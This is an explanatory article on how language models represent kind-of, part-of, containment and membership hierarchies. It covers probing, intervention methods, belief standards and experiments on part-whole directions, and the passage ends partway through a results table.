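# How language models represent part-whole and containment hierarchies

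## The relations in question and the workings of a language model

Osaka is in Japan, Japan is in Eastern Asia, and Eastern Asia is in Asia. This is a hierarchy, an arrangement that places smaller or narrower items beneath larger or broader ones. Much human knowledge is arranged this way. Species belong to genera, wheels to cars, and employees to firms. In each link, the lower item is the child and the upper item is the parent, so Japan is the parent of Osaka and a child of Eastern Asia. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn many such links as they learn to predict what comes next in text. It is less clear how they represent these links. A model might encode a hierarchy as a structure, with levels and rules that apply throughout, or it might store each fact separately, with no connection between "Osaka is in Japan" and "Osaka is in Asia".

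A person who knows the chain can answer questions they have never been asked. They can work out that Osaka is in Asia, that Japan is not in Osaka, and that the smallest region in the chain containing both Osaka and Beijing is Eastern Asia. They can also tell that some facts about Japan, such as its currency, also apply to Osaka, while others, such as its population, do not. If Osaka became part of another country, they would revise their beliefs about its currency, its government and perhaps its continent together.

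A hierarchy can be stored as fewer links than the statements that follow from them. Four items in a chain need three links, which support six true statements of the form "x is in y". *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) uses a hierarchy of places with one item at the top and 5, 22, 263 and 27,971 entries on the successive levels below it. One link for each entry below the top makes 28,261 links, and following them upwards gives 112,722 true statements. A large model could conceivably memorise all of these statements individually, so correct answers alone do not show whether it does that or stores the links and infers the rest.

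### Four relations

The kind-of relation links a narrower category to a broader one, or a thing to its category. For example, a car is a kind of vehicle, and Berlin is a city. Linguists call this relation hypernymy, and computer scientists often write it as "is-a". Miller and Hristea (2006) distinguish the two cases in *WordNet Nouns*, pointing out that "Women are numerous" makes sense but "Rosa Parks is numerous" does not, because "woman" names a class and "Rosa Parks" names an individual. An individual has no instances, so it is always at the bottom of a kind-of hierarchy.

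The part-of relation, or meronymy, links a part to its whole, such as a wheel to a car. Containment links a place to the larger place it lies in. Membership links an individual to a group or organisation it belongs to, such as an employee to a firm.

English often uses the same words for these different relations. Speakers say that a wheel is part of a car, that Osaka is part of Japan and that an employee is part of the firm. "Has" is ambiguous too. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (Proietti and Lenci, 2025) gives the example "Mary has a son", which fits the usual test phrase for parts but doesn't describe a part. *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations* (Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann, 1987) gives a more careful test, based on the question that each statement would answer. If someone wants to know what orioles are, "they're a kind of bird" is a good reply and "they have wings" is not,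 because wings are a reply to a question about parts. The two statements therefore express different relations.

The kind-of and membership relations are easy to confuse because both place an individual in something larger. Winston and colleagues distinguish them by why the individual belongs. A tree belongs to the category of trees because it resembles other trees, and it belongs to a forest because it stands near them. People belong to a group through social connection rather than physical closeness.

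Part-of and containment differ less often, but a thing can be inside another without being part of it. Wine in a cooler is not part of the cooler, and West Berlin lay inside East Germany without being part of it. The Everglades, by contrast, are both inside Florida and part of it. Some formal catalogues of relations include this distinction. *The Semanticscience Integrated Ontology (SIO) for biomedical research and knowledge discovery* defines a "contains" relation that holds only when one thing's region covers another's and the inner thing is not a part of the outer one. In most of political geography, a place inside a larger one is also part of it, so Sakata and colleagues can give a model the words "Osaka is part of" and expect "Japan".

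The same study uses one inclusion sign for both "Japan is in Eastern Asia" and "Babe Ruth is a baseball player". Combining the two relations this way is common in the literature, so a result about "hierarchy" may concern containment in one dataset and the kind-of relation in another.

### The rules

Write $R(x,y)$ for "x stands in relation R to y", with the child first. Transitivity is the rule that takes Osaka to Asia:

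$$R(x,y) \land R(y,z) \rightarrow R(x,z)$$

Antisymmetry is the rule that two different things cannot each be part of the other:

$$R(x,y) \land R(y,x) \rightarrow x = y$$

A partial order is a relation that obeys both rules and that everything bears to itself. The order is "partial" because it leaves some pairs unranked. For example, neither Osaka nor Beijing contains the other. The two rules also rule out loops. If A were in B, B in C and C in A, transitivity would put A in C, and antisymmetry would then make A and C the same thing.

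In everyday speech, "part" excludes the whole, so it sounds odd to say that a car is part of itself. Philosophers treat this as a choice of definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory of parts and wholes, *Mereology* (2003, revised 2026), one can start from a broad notion that lets a thing be part of itself, then define a proper part as a part that is not identical to the whole. Proietti and Lenci write antisymmetry as $P(x,y) \rightarrow \neg P(y,x)$. This strictly fits only proper parts, because it yields a contradiction when applied to a thing that is part of itself, but the distinction makes no difference for wheels and cars.

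Property inheritance is the inference that a thing has the properties of the category it belongs to. With $K$ for the kind-of relation and $F(c)$ for "things in category c have property F":

$$K(x,c) \land F(c) \rightarrow F(x)$$

Members of a category inherit its properties, so if birds have beaks and a canary is a bird, a canary has a beak. This rule is exact only when every member has the property. Most birds fly but ostriches do not, so for typical properties the rule gives a default that exceptions can override. The rule also fails for properties of the category as a whole, so belonging to a numerous group does not make Rosa Parks numerous.

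| Relation | Transitive? | Antisymmetric? | Do properties pass from parent to child? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind-of | Yes, between categories | Yes | Yes, with exceptions for typical properties |
| Part-of | Yes, within one type of part | Yes, in ordinary cases | No general rule |
| Containment | Yes | Yes | Some do, such as currency |
| Membership | Not in general | Yes, in ordinary cases | No general rule |

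A kind-of chain can start with an individual (Hamburg is a city, cities are human settlements, so Hamburg is a human settlement), but every later link must connect two categories. Membership is the least orderly of the four relations. A footballer is a member of a club, and the club is a member of a league, but the footballer is not a member of the league.

Antisymmetry seems less open to dispute than transitivity. Proietti and Lenci take it to hold for every type of part, which is partly why they chose it for their tests of language models. Some philosophers doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that a statue and its clay are distinct but are parts of each other. Few philosophers share that view, and it doesn't affect cases like the wheel and the car.

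Psychologists have asked much the same question about human memory as researchers ask about language models. In 1969 Allan Collins and Ross Quillian timed people as they judged simple sentences. People confirmed "a canary can sing" faster than "a canary can fly", and took longer still over "a canary has skin". Collins and Quillian inferred that memory stores singing with canaries, flying with birds and skin with animals, so more distant properties take extra steps to retrieve. Later results complicated this account. People confirm "a robin is a bird" faster than "an ostrich is a bird", although both animals are one link away from "bird". Timing therefore did not settle whether people derive inherited facts or store them separately with each concept.

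### Six kinds of part, and why chains break

A branch is part of a tree, and the tree is part of a forest, but the branch is not part of the forest. A finger is part of an employee, and the employee is part of a firm, but the finger is not part of the firm. If the part-of relation is transitive, each of these examples must contain a mistake.

Winston and colleagues attribute the problem to the word "part", which they say covers six relations. Three features distinguish these relations. A part is functional if its role restricts where it can be, as a cup's handle can go in only a few positions. It resembles the whole if it is the same kind of stuff, as a slice of pie is pie. It is separable if one could in principle remove it.

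| Type | Example | Functional | Resembles the whole | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component of an object | handle–cup | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member of a collection | tree–forest | No | No | Yes |
| Portion of a mass | slice–pie | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stuff of an object | steel–bike | No | No | No |
| Feature of an activity | paying–shopping | Yes | No | No |
| Place in an area | Everglades–Florida | No | Yes | No |

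The scheme cuts across the four relations above. Membership appears in it as the member–collection type, and ordinary geographic containment as the place–area type.

On this account, transitivity holds as long as every link in a chain is of the same type. A carburettor is a component of an engine and the engine is a component of a car, so the carburettor is a component of the car. A branch is a component of a tree and the tree is a member of a forest, but it does not follow that the branch is "part of" the forest, because no single sense of "part" covers both links. The error is easier to notice when the narrower words are used throughout. A finger is a component of an employee and the employee is a member of a firm, but the finger is neither a component nor a member of the firm. Winston and colleagues give a failing example for each of the 15 pairs of different types.

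Some of the 15 are more convincing than others. They rest on the three researchers' own judgement of sentences they made up. One of them marks "This tree is part of Germany", said of a tree in the Black Forest, as an invalid conclusion, and plenty of speakers would accept it. There is also some danger of circularity. The paper classes a kitchen as a place in a house, and not as a component of it, partly because "The refrigerator is part of the house" sounds wrong. Anyone to whom it sounds fine has no failure to explain. The footballer is awkward from the other side, since that chain seems to use the member–collection type twice and still breaks. (The paper files Belgium's place in NATO under components, and a defender could do the same with the club and the league.)

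Some philosophers give a different reply, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. They argue that being a *functional* or *direct* part need not be transitive, because these relations add a restriction to parthood, but that parthood itself is transitive. On that view, my fingers are part of my team in the broad sense, just not directly. Others find this absurd and conclude that belonging to a group is not parthood.

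It may not matter much who is right when testing a language model. A model that answered "yes" to every two-step part-of question would get the branch and the forest wrong, and one that always answered "no" would get the carburettor wrong. To answer well, a model has to take account of the type of each link, which the word "part" does not reveal. Chaffin, Herrmann and Winston hold in *An empirical taxonomy of part-whole relations* that context reveals the type.

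A chain that mixes different families of relations can still support a conclusion, though a weaker one. The wheel is part of the bike and the bike is in the garage, so the wheel is in the garage, though it is not part of the garage. Winston and colleagues rank the relations by how much they require. Being inside something requires only inclusion, being a part also requires a connection, and being a kind of something requires similarity as well. A mixed chain supports only the least demanding relation in it. *Ontology design patterns to disambiguate relations between genes and gene products* provides rules of this sort in machine-readable form, including one that gives every part the location of its whole. By the same reasoning, the branch is at least *in* the forest. We can't conclude that the finger is in the firm, because a firm is not a region of space.

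### Trees, tangled graphs and WordNet

In a partial order, a child may have any number of parents. In a tree, every item except the one at the top (the root) has exactly one parent, so each item has a single path upwards and a definite depth. Sakata and colleagues built all five of their datasets as trees, which lets them label each link by its depth. This is a simplification, since a person can have more than one occupation and Russia lies in both Europe and Asia.

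When children can have several parents, the hierarchy is a directed graph without cycles, and there may be more than one correct answer to "what is the parent of x?" Miller and Hristea classify Mars as both a terrestrial planet, because its surface is rocky, and a superior planet, because its orbit is outside the Earth's. Multiple parents are relatively rare in kind-of hierarchies but common in part-of hierarchies, where a handle can be part of a cup, a door, a knife or a suitcase.

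Whether "a wheel is part of a car" is true depends on how "part of" is defined. *Relations in biomedical ontologies* uses a strict definition, in which one class is part of another only if every instance of it is, at any time, part of some instance of the other. Cell nuclei and cells come close to meeting this definition, but wheels and cars do not, because some wheels are on bicycles. Test sentences about everyday objects rely on a looser reading, roughly that cars normally have wheels.

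Most experiments on categories take their trees from WordNet, a lexical database of English that the psychologist George Miller and colleagues at Princeton began in the 1980s. Its basic unit is a set of words that share one meaning. Lexicographers link each noun set to a broader one with a pointer, as in oak → tree → plant → organism, and software adds the reverse pointers. Chains rarely have more than about a dozen levels, and many of the middle levels are technical, such as "finch" and "passerine" between "canary" and "bird". WordNet also has pointers for three types of part (component, member and stuff).

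The compilers designed it as an inheritance system, so that whatever is true of a category should be true of everything below it. This forced some odd choices, such as adding a category for wheeled vehicles because sleds would inherit wheels if wheels were parts of vehicles in general.

Early versions of WordNet did not separate individuals from classes, so they treated "Berlin is a city" the same way as "a peach is a drupe". Miller and Hristea went through 24,073 synonym sets by hand and tagged 7,671 as instances. They could not agree on some, such as the Bible, which Hristea considered an individual sacred text and Miller considered a class that includes the King James and other versions. The same revision gave the nouns a single root, "entity".

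Open English Wordnet, which now publishes yearly editions of the database, moved proper nouns to a separate resource in December 2025. The standard edition now covers only common words, so researchers who want cities or baseball players have to use an extended edition or another source. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) adopts WordNet's kind-of graph as its working definition of semantic hierarchy. This is convenient, but a model can then be scored as wrong for differing from a lexicographer's classification.

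### Inside the model

In WordNet, a link is a pointer that anyone can look up. A language model instead has weights, which are numbers set during training, and the vectors that those weights produce from a given text.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often one token, while "Eastern Asia" takes at least two. The model looks up a starting vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. The vector for token $i$ after layer $\ell$ is called a hidden state, $\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)}$. Sakata and colleagues study models with 3 to 14 billion weights, whose hidden states each contain roughly 3,000 to 5,000 numbers.

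In the usual design each layer makes two additions to every hidden state. Leaving out some rescaling, they are:

$$\mathbf{a}_i = \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell-1)} + \mathrm{Attention}\big(\mathbf{h}_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, \mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

$$\mathbf{h}_i^{(\ell)} = \mathbf{a}_i + \mathrm{FeedForward}(\mathbf{a}_i)$$

Attention moves information between tokens. For each position, the model compares the current vector with those at the same and earlier positions, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds up transformed copies of the vectors using those weights. In "Osaka is part of", only attention can carry information about Osaka to the word "of". The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size.

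After the last layer the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible continuation. Each token $t$ has an unembedding vector $\mathbf{u}_t$, and the score is its inner product with the final hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ at the last position. An exponential and a division turn the scores into next-token probabilities:

$$P(t \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{h})}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\mathbf{u}_{t'} \cdot \mathbf{h})}$$

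If the model continues "Osaka is part of" with "Japan", the final hidden state at "of" has a larger inner product with the unembedding vector for "Japan" than with the unembedding vector for any other token.

Researchers can look for a hierarchy in a model's unembedding vectors or in its hidden states. Unembedding vectors are fixed after training, so "Japan" has the same one in every sentence. Each token has exactly one, so a name that spans several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", has none of its own. Hidden states change with the layer and the preceding text, and they can represent longer names because attention lets the last token of a name gather information from the tokens before it. Sakata and colleagues therefore represent a child by the hidden state at the last token of its name.

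Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at "Osaka" in "Osaka is part of" therefore cannot depend on the words that follow it. Unless earlier text has mentioned Japan, any information about Japan in that hidden state has to come from the weights.

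## What counts as representing a hierarchy

Two hypothetical models give identical answers about Osaka, Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia. The list model stores the six true containment statements about them as separate entries and answers "no" to anything missing from the list. The map model assigns each place a stretch of a line instead of storing statements, with Asia running from 0 to 100, Eastern Asia from 0 to 30, Japan from 0 to 10 and Osaka from 3 to 4. It answers "Is x in y?" by checking whether x's stretch falls within y's.

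The rules of containment always hold in the map model. If Osaka's stretch is within Japan's and Japan's is within Asia's, then Osaka's must be within Asia's, and two different stretches can't each lie within the other. In the list model, these rules hold only if every entry happens to be right.

To tell them apart, we can teach both models that Kobe is in Japan and nothing else about Kobe. The list model has no entry for Kobe and Asia, so it answers "no" when asked whether Kobe is in Asia. The map model places Kobe somewhere between 0 and 10, so it answers "yes". In a harder test, a model learns every direct link in Africa (Cairo in Egypt, Egypt in Northern Africa) but sees statements that span two links only for other continents. If it then places Cairo in Africa, it has learned more than just pairing European cities with Europe.

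Reversed questions also help distinguish a list from a map. A list arranged by child can't be used to look up a city in Japan, but a map can be used to look up either the city or the country.

The last test is to change one link. If Osaka joins France, the list model changes one entry and still puts Osaka in Asia. The map model moves Osaka's stretch into France's, which also moves Osaka from Asia to Europe. But if Japan itself moves to Europe, the map model shifts only Japan's stretch. Osaka stays at 3 to 4, which is still in Asia but no longer in Japan. Positions keep an item consistent with everything above it, but the items below it move with it only if the model records their positions relative to their parent.

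Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, give a mathematical version of this contrast. Let $\Phi(u)$ be the vector for item $u$ and $s(u,v)$ the model's score for $v$ as a neighbour of $u$. A look-up memory gives every item an arbitrary vector, roughly at right angles to the others, and keeps the set of links $E$ in a separate matrix:

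$$s(u,v) = \Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v), \qquad W = \sum_{(a,b)\in E} \Phi(a)\,\Phi(b)^\top$$

When a memory stores links in a matrix, the score for two items is high only if their link was stored. A geometric memory has no such matrix. Its score for items $u$ and $v$ is $\Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v)$, and the vectors reflect how close the items are in the whole graph, even if they never appeared together in training.

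Researchers trained small models from scratch on graphs with thousands of unbranched arms running out from a centre. The training data included every pair of neighbours, in both directions. For 75% of the arms, the models also learned to name the innermost item when given the outermost, which is like naming the continent a city is in. On the remaining arms, the models did this with up to 100% accuracy, compared with less than 0.1% for guessing. When the researchers froze the item vectors, which leaves only look-up available, the models failed.

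This shows that networks can form a map from single links, though only for abstract graphs. The map falls short of a hierarchy because a dot product is the same in both directions, so Osaka is as close to Japan as Japan is to Osaka. Something else has to mark which is the parent, as the length of the stretches does in the map model.

### Five criteria

Researchers who disagree about whether a language model represents a hierarchy are sometimes applying different standards. The table lists five standards, each usually harder to meet than the one before.

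| Criterion | What it adds | A case that meets it but not the next |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | The model has the facts | A model affirms every true pair, but also affirms "Japan is in Osaka" because the names often occur together |
| Answers that obey the rules | The facts are consistent with each other | A complete and correct list of pairs |
| Decodable structure | A probe can read an item's container from its hidden state, even for unfamiliar items | A hidden state contains the information but later layers ignore it |
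| Structure that is used | Changing the hidden state changes the answers to match | A model uses one code for places and an unrelated one for occupations |
| One format across domains | The model has something like a general notion of hierarchy | |

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a look-up table can reproduce any finite set of answers, so no fixed test of behaviour can rule one out. Success on cases that the table could not contain is evidence against it. One of his examples is a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. A quarter of the game tree was missing from its training data, but it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on games drawn from the whole tree.

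*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) illustrates the difference between showing that information can be decoded from a model and showing that the model uses it. A linear readout of a transformer's internal features for Manhattan street intersections recovers their latitude and longitude with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.988 on intersections not used to fit the readout. The paper states that it does not show the model using these coordinates, so the model may or may not use them. Sakata and colleagues measured decodability and use separately for hierarchies and found that one can be high while the other is low.

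The criteria aren't strictly nested. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation, and they distinguish carrying information from carrying it in a usable format. Signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify an object, but the brain has to process them further before a simple decoder could identify it. A language model might likewise use a containment structure that no linear probe can read. It might also use a well-organised structure and still give wrong answers, for example because the structure has Osaka in the wrong place.

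### Probes and their controls

To find out whether the hidden state at "Osaka" carries information about Japan, a researcher runs the model on thousands of place names and saves the hidden state at the last token of each name, at one layer. The researcher labels each hidden state with its country and trains a probe on most of them to predict the label. A linear probe learns a matrix $W$ and a vector $\mathbf{b}$ such that the largest entry of $W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}$ marks the country for hidden state $\mathbf{h}$. The probe's score on the remaining names measures how well it can predict the country from the hidden state.

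A high score may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the model has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same probe on random labels, which it can predict only by memorising them. They call the difference between the real-label and random-label scores selectivity. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on models trained on nested brackets scored 1.000 with real labels and about 0.24 with shuffled ones, which is no better than a baseline that uses only the position in the sequence.

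*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this control because random labels can make a trivial task, which a pure memoriser solves best. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions it, having found that scores on random labels dropped substantially when the hidden states came from an untrained network. These scores therefore depend on the hidden states as well as on the probe.

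Hewitt and Liang's control task is harder to apply to hierarchies. They gave each word one random label wherever it occurred, so a probe could memorise the label and reuse it at test time. But a list of cities usually contains each city once. Learning a random country for Kobe doesn't help the probe label Kyoto, so the control score will fall to chance however powerful the probe is. A more informative control would keep cities with their real countries and shuffle the countries into invented continents, so that one continent contains Japan, Peru and Norway. If a probe sorts cities it wasn't trained on into invented continents as accurately as into real ones, it is recognising each city's country and has memorised which continent that country belongs to.

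An untrained network is a useful baseline. The Manhattan readout reached an $R^2$ of 0.534 on a network with random weights, so it could get more than half of a perfect score without the model having learned anything.

Holding out whole branches is a stricter test than holding out single names. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested probes that predict a place's coordinates from its name. When he trained them on four continents and tested them on the fifth, predictions from every kind of vector he tried were worse than guessing the average location. Random splits had hidden this because the training set included other cities from each test city's country. An ordinary classifier can't be tested this way on containment, since it has no label for a country it has never seen. Sakata and colleagues avoid this problem by building a vector for each parent, which lets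 them train on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and test on Asia and Africa.

Barenholtz's main concern is word similarity. He replaced the language model's hidden states with static word vectors, which are based on the words that appear near each word in a body of text and stay the same in every sentence. GloVe vectors gave an $R^2$ of 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both from Llama-2-7B's hidden states. Most of the model's advantage came from information about the country. Assigning each place the average coordinates of its true country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96 and 0.97, and within countries Llama's predictions correlated only weakly with the true coordinates (0.35 and 0.23).

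That weakens the idea that the model has a detailed map, but it has different implications for containment. A containment probe is meant to read which country a city is in, and word associations supply this most easily, so the probe needs a word-vector baseline even more than a coordinate probe does. Beating the baseline would show that the model adds something to those associations, but if the probe fails to beat it, the model could still have learned containment from them and use it.

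### Interventions

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend using probes to form hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by changing the hidden state. The researcher stops the model partway, edits one hidden state, runs the remaining layers, and compares the new output probabilities with the old ones.

One kind of edit removes information. If a probe reads a property along direction $\mathbf{w}$, the edit subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

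$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - \frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{w}$$

If removing part of a model's internal representation stops it from answering "Japan", that part contributed to the answer. If the answer doesn't change, the model may still hold the same information along other directions. For this reason, *Refit the Probe* argues that deleting a single direction does not test whether a model needs the information.

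Other edits replace information. A researcher can copy the relevant part of the hidden state from a run on "Paris" into a run on "Osaka", or add a scaled concept vector for France and subtract a scaled one for Japan. If the model then continues "Osaka is part of" with "France", the edit has worked, at least on that prompt.

An edit that makes a model say Osaka is in France may not have changed a hierarchy, because a vector that only makes the word "France" more likely would produce the same answer. Yetman requires that a system use information in a way that fits its content, and notes that mopping up a spill with a map of Toronto is not using it as a map. If the model uses the edited information as part of a hierarchy, it should also put Osaka in Europe and give its currency as the euro, while its answers about Kyoto and about Osaka's population stay the same.

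Interventions also need controls, because a large enough push in any direction will disturb a model. Researchers therefore compare the edit with random directions of the same length. They can also build a "concept vector" for a set of unrelated cities and check that it has a smaller effect than the vector for Japan. These comparisons need more than one random draw. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares randomised labels with randomised directions and finds that the two controls differ more in their spread than in their averages, so the same result can look unusual against one control but not the other.

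Even in a well-controlled experiment, a successful edit doesn't reveal the whole mechanism. Barez and colleagues warn that an edit may affect several features at once, or produce the expected answer through a process the model doesn't normally use.

### Positions or steps

Under the geometric hypothesis, a model arranges its vectors so that containment corresponds to a regular spatial relation between them, such as a shared direction. The hidden state at "Osaka" would then encode that Osaka is in Asia as directly as it encodes that Osaka is in Japan. Under the retrieval hypothesis, a model stores individual containment links and follows them one at a time. To name Osaka's continent, it would first retrieve Japan, the bridge entity, and then use Japan to retrieve Asia.

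The two hypotheses predict different results when a researcher replaces the bridge entity. Suppose that Japan becomes readable in some middle layer as the model processes "Osaka is on the continent of", and the researcher swaps it for France. The answer should change to Europe under the retrieval hypothesis but remain Asia under the geometric hypothesis, which holds that the model does not use Japan to get from Osaka to Asia.

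They also respond differently to changes higher in the hierarchy. If an edit moves Japan to Europe, a model that follows links will also place Osaka in Europe, because it still gets from Osaka to the continent through Japan. A model that stores a separate position for Osaka will leave it in Asia, like the map model above.

Errors can also help show whether a model follows links or uses positions. If it retrieves each link correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get 81% of two-link questions right and 73% of three-link questions. If it uses positions, accuracy doesn't fall with each added link in this way. It could even rise, because a slightly misplaced city may be in the wrong country but on the right continent. This comparison works best with obscure places, because a model may well have memorised "Osaka is in Asia".

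Nothing forces a model to do only one of these things. The two memories that Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe can simply add up:

$$s(u,v) = \Phi(u)\cdot\Phi(v) + \Phi(u)^\top W\,\Phi(v)$$

In their smallest networks, look-up could form within 2 training steps, while geometry took about 100. They think transformers still have room to become more geometric. The hypotheses can also be true at different scales. If one linear map takes the vector for any city to the vector for its country, each link is geometric, but the model may still need to apply such maps one after another to reach the continent.

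### When a model believes that Osaka is in Asia

Saying that a model *believes* that Osaka is in Asia is a further claim. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for an internal representation of truth, meaning one that separates sentences the model treats as true from those it treats as false. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

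*Accuracy* requires the representation to be correct on questions the model should be able to answer. *Coherence* requires it to be consistent across paraphrases and logically related statements, so that a model that represents "Osaka is in Japan" as true also represents "Japan contains Osaka" as true and "Osaka is not in Japan" as false. *Uniformity* requires the same method of reading the representation to work across subjects, from cities to plants. *Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when producing its output.

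Herrmann and Levinstein argue that no single criterion, such as accuracy, coherence or use, is enough to show that a model represents a belief. An earlier study by other researchers trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using only statements without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence is too easy to satisfy, since a representation that tracks "most Westerners believe this" would be about as consistent as one that tracks "this is true". Use is hard to test because a model's aims are unclear, and a deceptive model would also rely on true beliefs.

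A coherence standard based on negation and conjunction misses some inconsistent beliefs about hierarchies. A model that accepts "Osaka is in Japan" and "Japan is in Asia" but denies "Osaka is in Asia" violates neither rule. Its answers contradict each other only if containment is assumed to be transitive, so tests of beliefs about containment have to include that premise.

Yetman objects that "use" is too unspecific. He wants the internal state to play a causal part in the mechanism behind the model's behaviour, and to support behaviour that stays reliable when circumstances vary. A different objection to uniformity is that it concerns the investigator's convenience. A model with separate marks for cities and plants might have good beliefs about both. Herrmann and Levinstein largely concede this, calling the standard pragmatic and expecting its application to change as tools improve.

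A more basic objection is that belief doesn't depend on internal marks. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) contrasts representationalists, who take a belief to be an internal item with the right content and causal powers, with dispositionalists, who define it by how a system is disposed to behave. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside because they consider a language model's behaviour too limited to reveal stable beliefs. Later evidence weakens that reason. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested models on 500 cases in each of three areas, including kidney disease screening, with 16 differently worded questions and decisions per case. They used some of the answers to infer a single number for the model's degree of belief, then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80–95%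 of the time.

On this behavioural view, a capable model may well believe that Osaka is in Asia. The list model would also count as believing this if its answers stayed the same however the question was worded. A model can therefore have beliefs about a hierarchy, in a reasonable sense of the word, without representing the hierarchy as a structure.

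## Whether models have one general part-of relation

A wheel is part of a car, a wing is part of a bird and a roof is part of a house. A model with one general part-of relation would encode all three links in the same way, and could apply what it had learned about parts and wholes to objects that rarely appeared in its training data. A model could also have separate associations for vehicles, birds and buildings, with little in common except the English word "part". Proietti and Lenci looked for a general relation by questioning models, comparing the probabilities of sentences, and searching the models' token vectors for a direction from wholes to their parts.

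### Questions in both directions

The pairs came from a study in which 725 people listed the features of everyday things, and from ConceptNet, a public database of common-sense facts that contains more technical and uncommon parts. A pair counted as correct only if the model answered "yes" to "Is the wheel a part of the car?" and "no" to "Is the car a part of the wheel?" A model that answers "yes" whenever two words are related would fail the reversed question.

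GPT-4 met this requirement for 69% of the ConceptNet pairs, and for 66% when given true-or-false statements instead of questions. The open model Llama 2 7B and its chat version scored around chance or well below it.

Some of GPT-4's failures on ConceptNet may be due to obscure or doubtful entries in the database. A second test mostly avoids this problem. Proietti and Lenci collected 11,627 parts of 847 objects by asking GPT-4 to list them. They checked about 4,000 by hand and found 97.5% correct. They then tested GPT-4 on the parts it had listed, and it met the requirement for 81% of them with questions and 75% with statements. If the checked sample is typical, wrong parts explain only two or three points of the 19-point shortfall with questions.

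Answering a question also requires a model to follow instructions, so the researchers also ran a test without instructions. They compared the probability a model gave to a sentence such as "The wheel is a part of the car" with the probability it gave to the reverse, "The car is a part of the wheel". Both Llama models gave the true sentence the higher probability for about 75% of pairs. For nonsense pairs such as zebra and table, each order had the higher probability about half the time.

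That baseline is weaker than it looks because nonsense pairs have no correct order, so any model would score about 50% on a random set, whatever it based its preferences on. The Llama models might have learned only that "wheel" and "handle" tend to come before "part of", and "car" and "house" after it. If so, they would also prefer "The wheel is a part of the cathedral" to its reversal. Testing mismatched pairs like this one would show how much of the 75% depends on knowing which part belongs to which whole.

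It is also unclear whether any of these tests measure antisymmetry as a rule. GPT-4 could reject "the car is a part of the wheel" because of what it has learned about cars and wheels, without applying any general principle. *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives* (2025) describes a format that comes closer, in which the model receives a sentence as a premise and judges whether the same sentence with its terms swapped follows from it or contradicts it. If the sentence used invented words ("a dax is part of a wug"), the model could not rely on facts about particular objects.

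### The part-of difference vector

If "part of" corresponds to a direction, then subtracting the vector for "car" from the vector for "wheel" should give a result that points roughly the same way as "wing" minus "bird". Proietti and Lenci tested this on 1,742 pairs, using the two Llama models' unembedding vectors and the starting vectors that the models look up for each token. They first rescaled each set of vectors so that it had the same spread in every direction. Write $\gamma(m_i)$ and $\gamma(h_i)$ for the rescaled vectors of the part and the whole in pair $i$. The part-of direction is the average difference over all $n$ pairs:

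$$\hat{\gamma} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\gamma(m_i)-\gamma(h_i)\big]$$

To test a pair, they computed the average direction from the other pairs and took its inner product with the tested pair's difference. A positive number means the pair points the same way as the others, and zero means it is at right angles to them.

Random pairs of words scored 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.41. Part-whole pairs averaged between 7.6 and 10.7, depending on the model and the set of vectors. But their scores varied widely, and only 69–73% were above zero. Between 10% and 14% scored higher than every random pair. So there is some common direction, but many part-whole pairs do not follow it.

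Even a positive inner product for every pair would not have shown that the model represents a part-of relation. The inner product for a pair is $\hat{\gamma}\cdot\gamma(m_i)$ minus $\hat{\gamma}\cdot\gamma(h_i)$, which is positive whenever the part has the higher score along the direction. If every pair were positive, the scores would rank all the words on a single scale, with each part above its whole. Such a scale is automatically antisymmetric and transitive, but it would probably place "wheel" above "cathedral" as well as above "car". A model could use the scale to identify which of two related things is the part, but it would need some other way to identify which things are related.

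Proietti and Lenci then computed a separate direction for each of four classes of whole. The table gives the average inner product of each class's pairs with each direction, using the chat model's unembedding vectors.

| Pairs tested | Vehicle direction | Mammal direction | Building direction | Bird direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 33 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Mammals | −2 | 34 | 4 | 9 |
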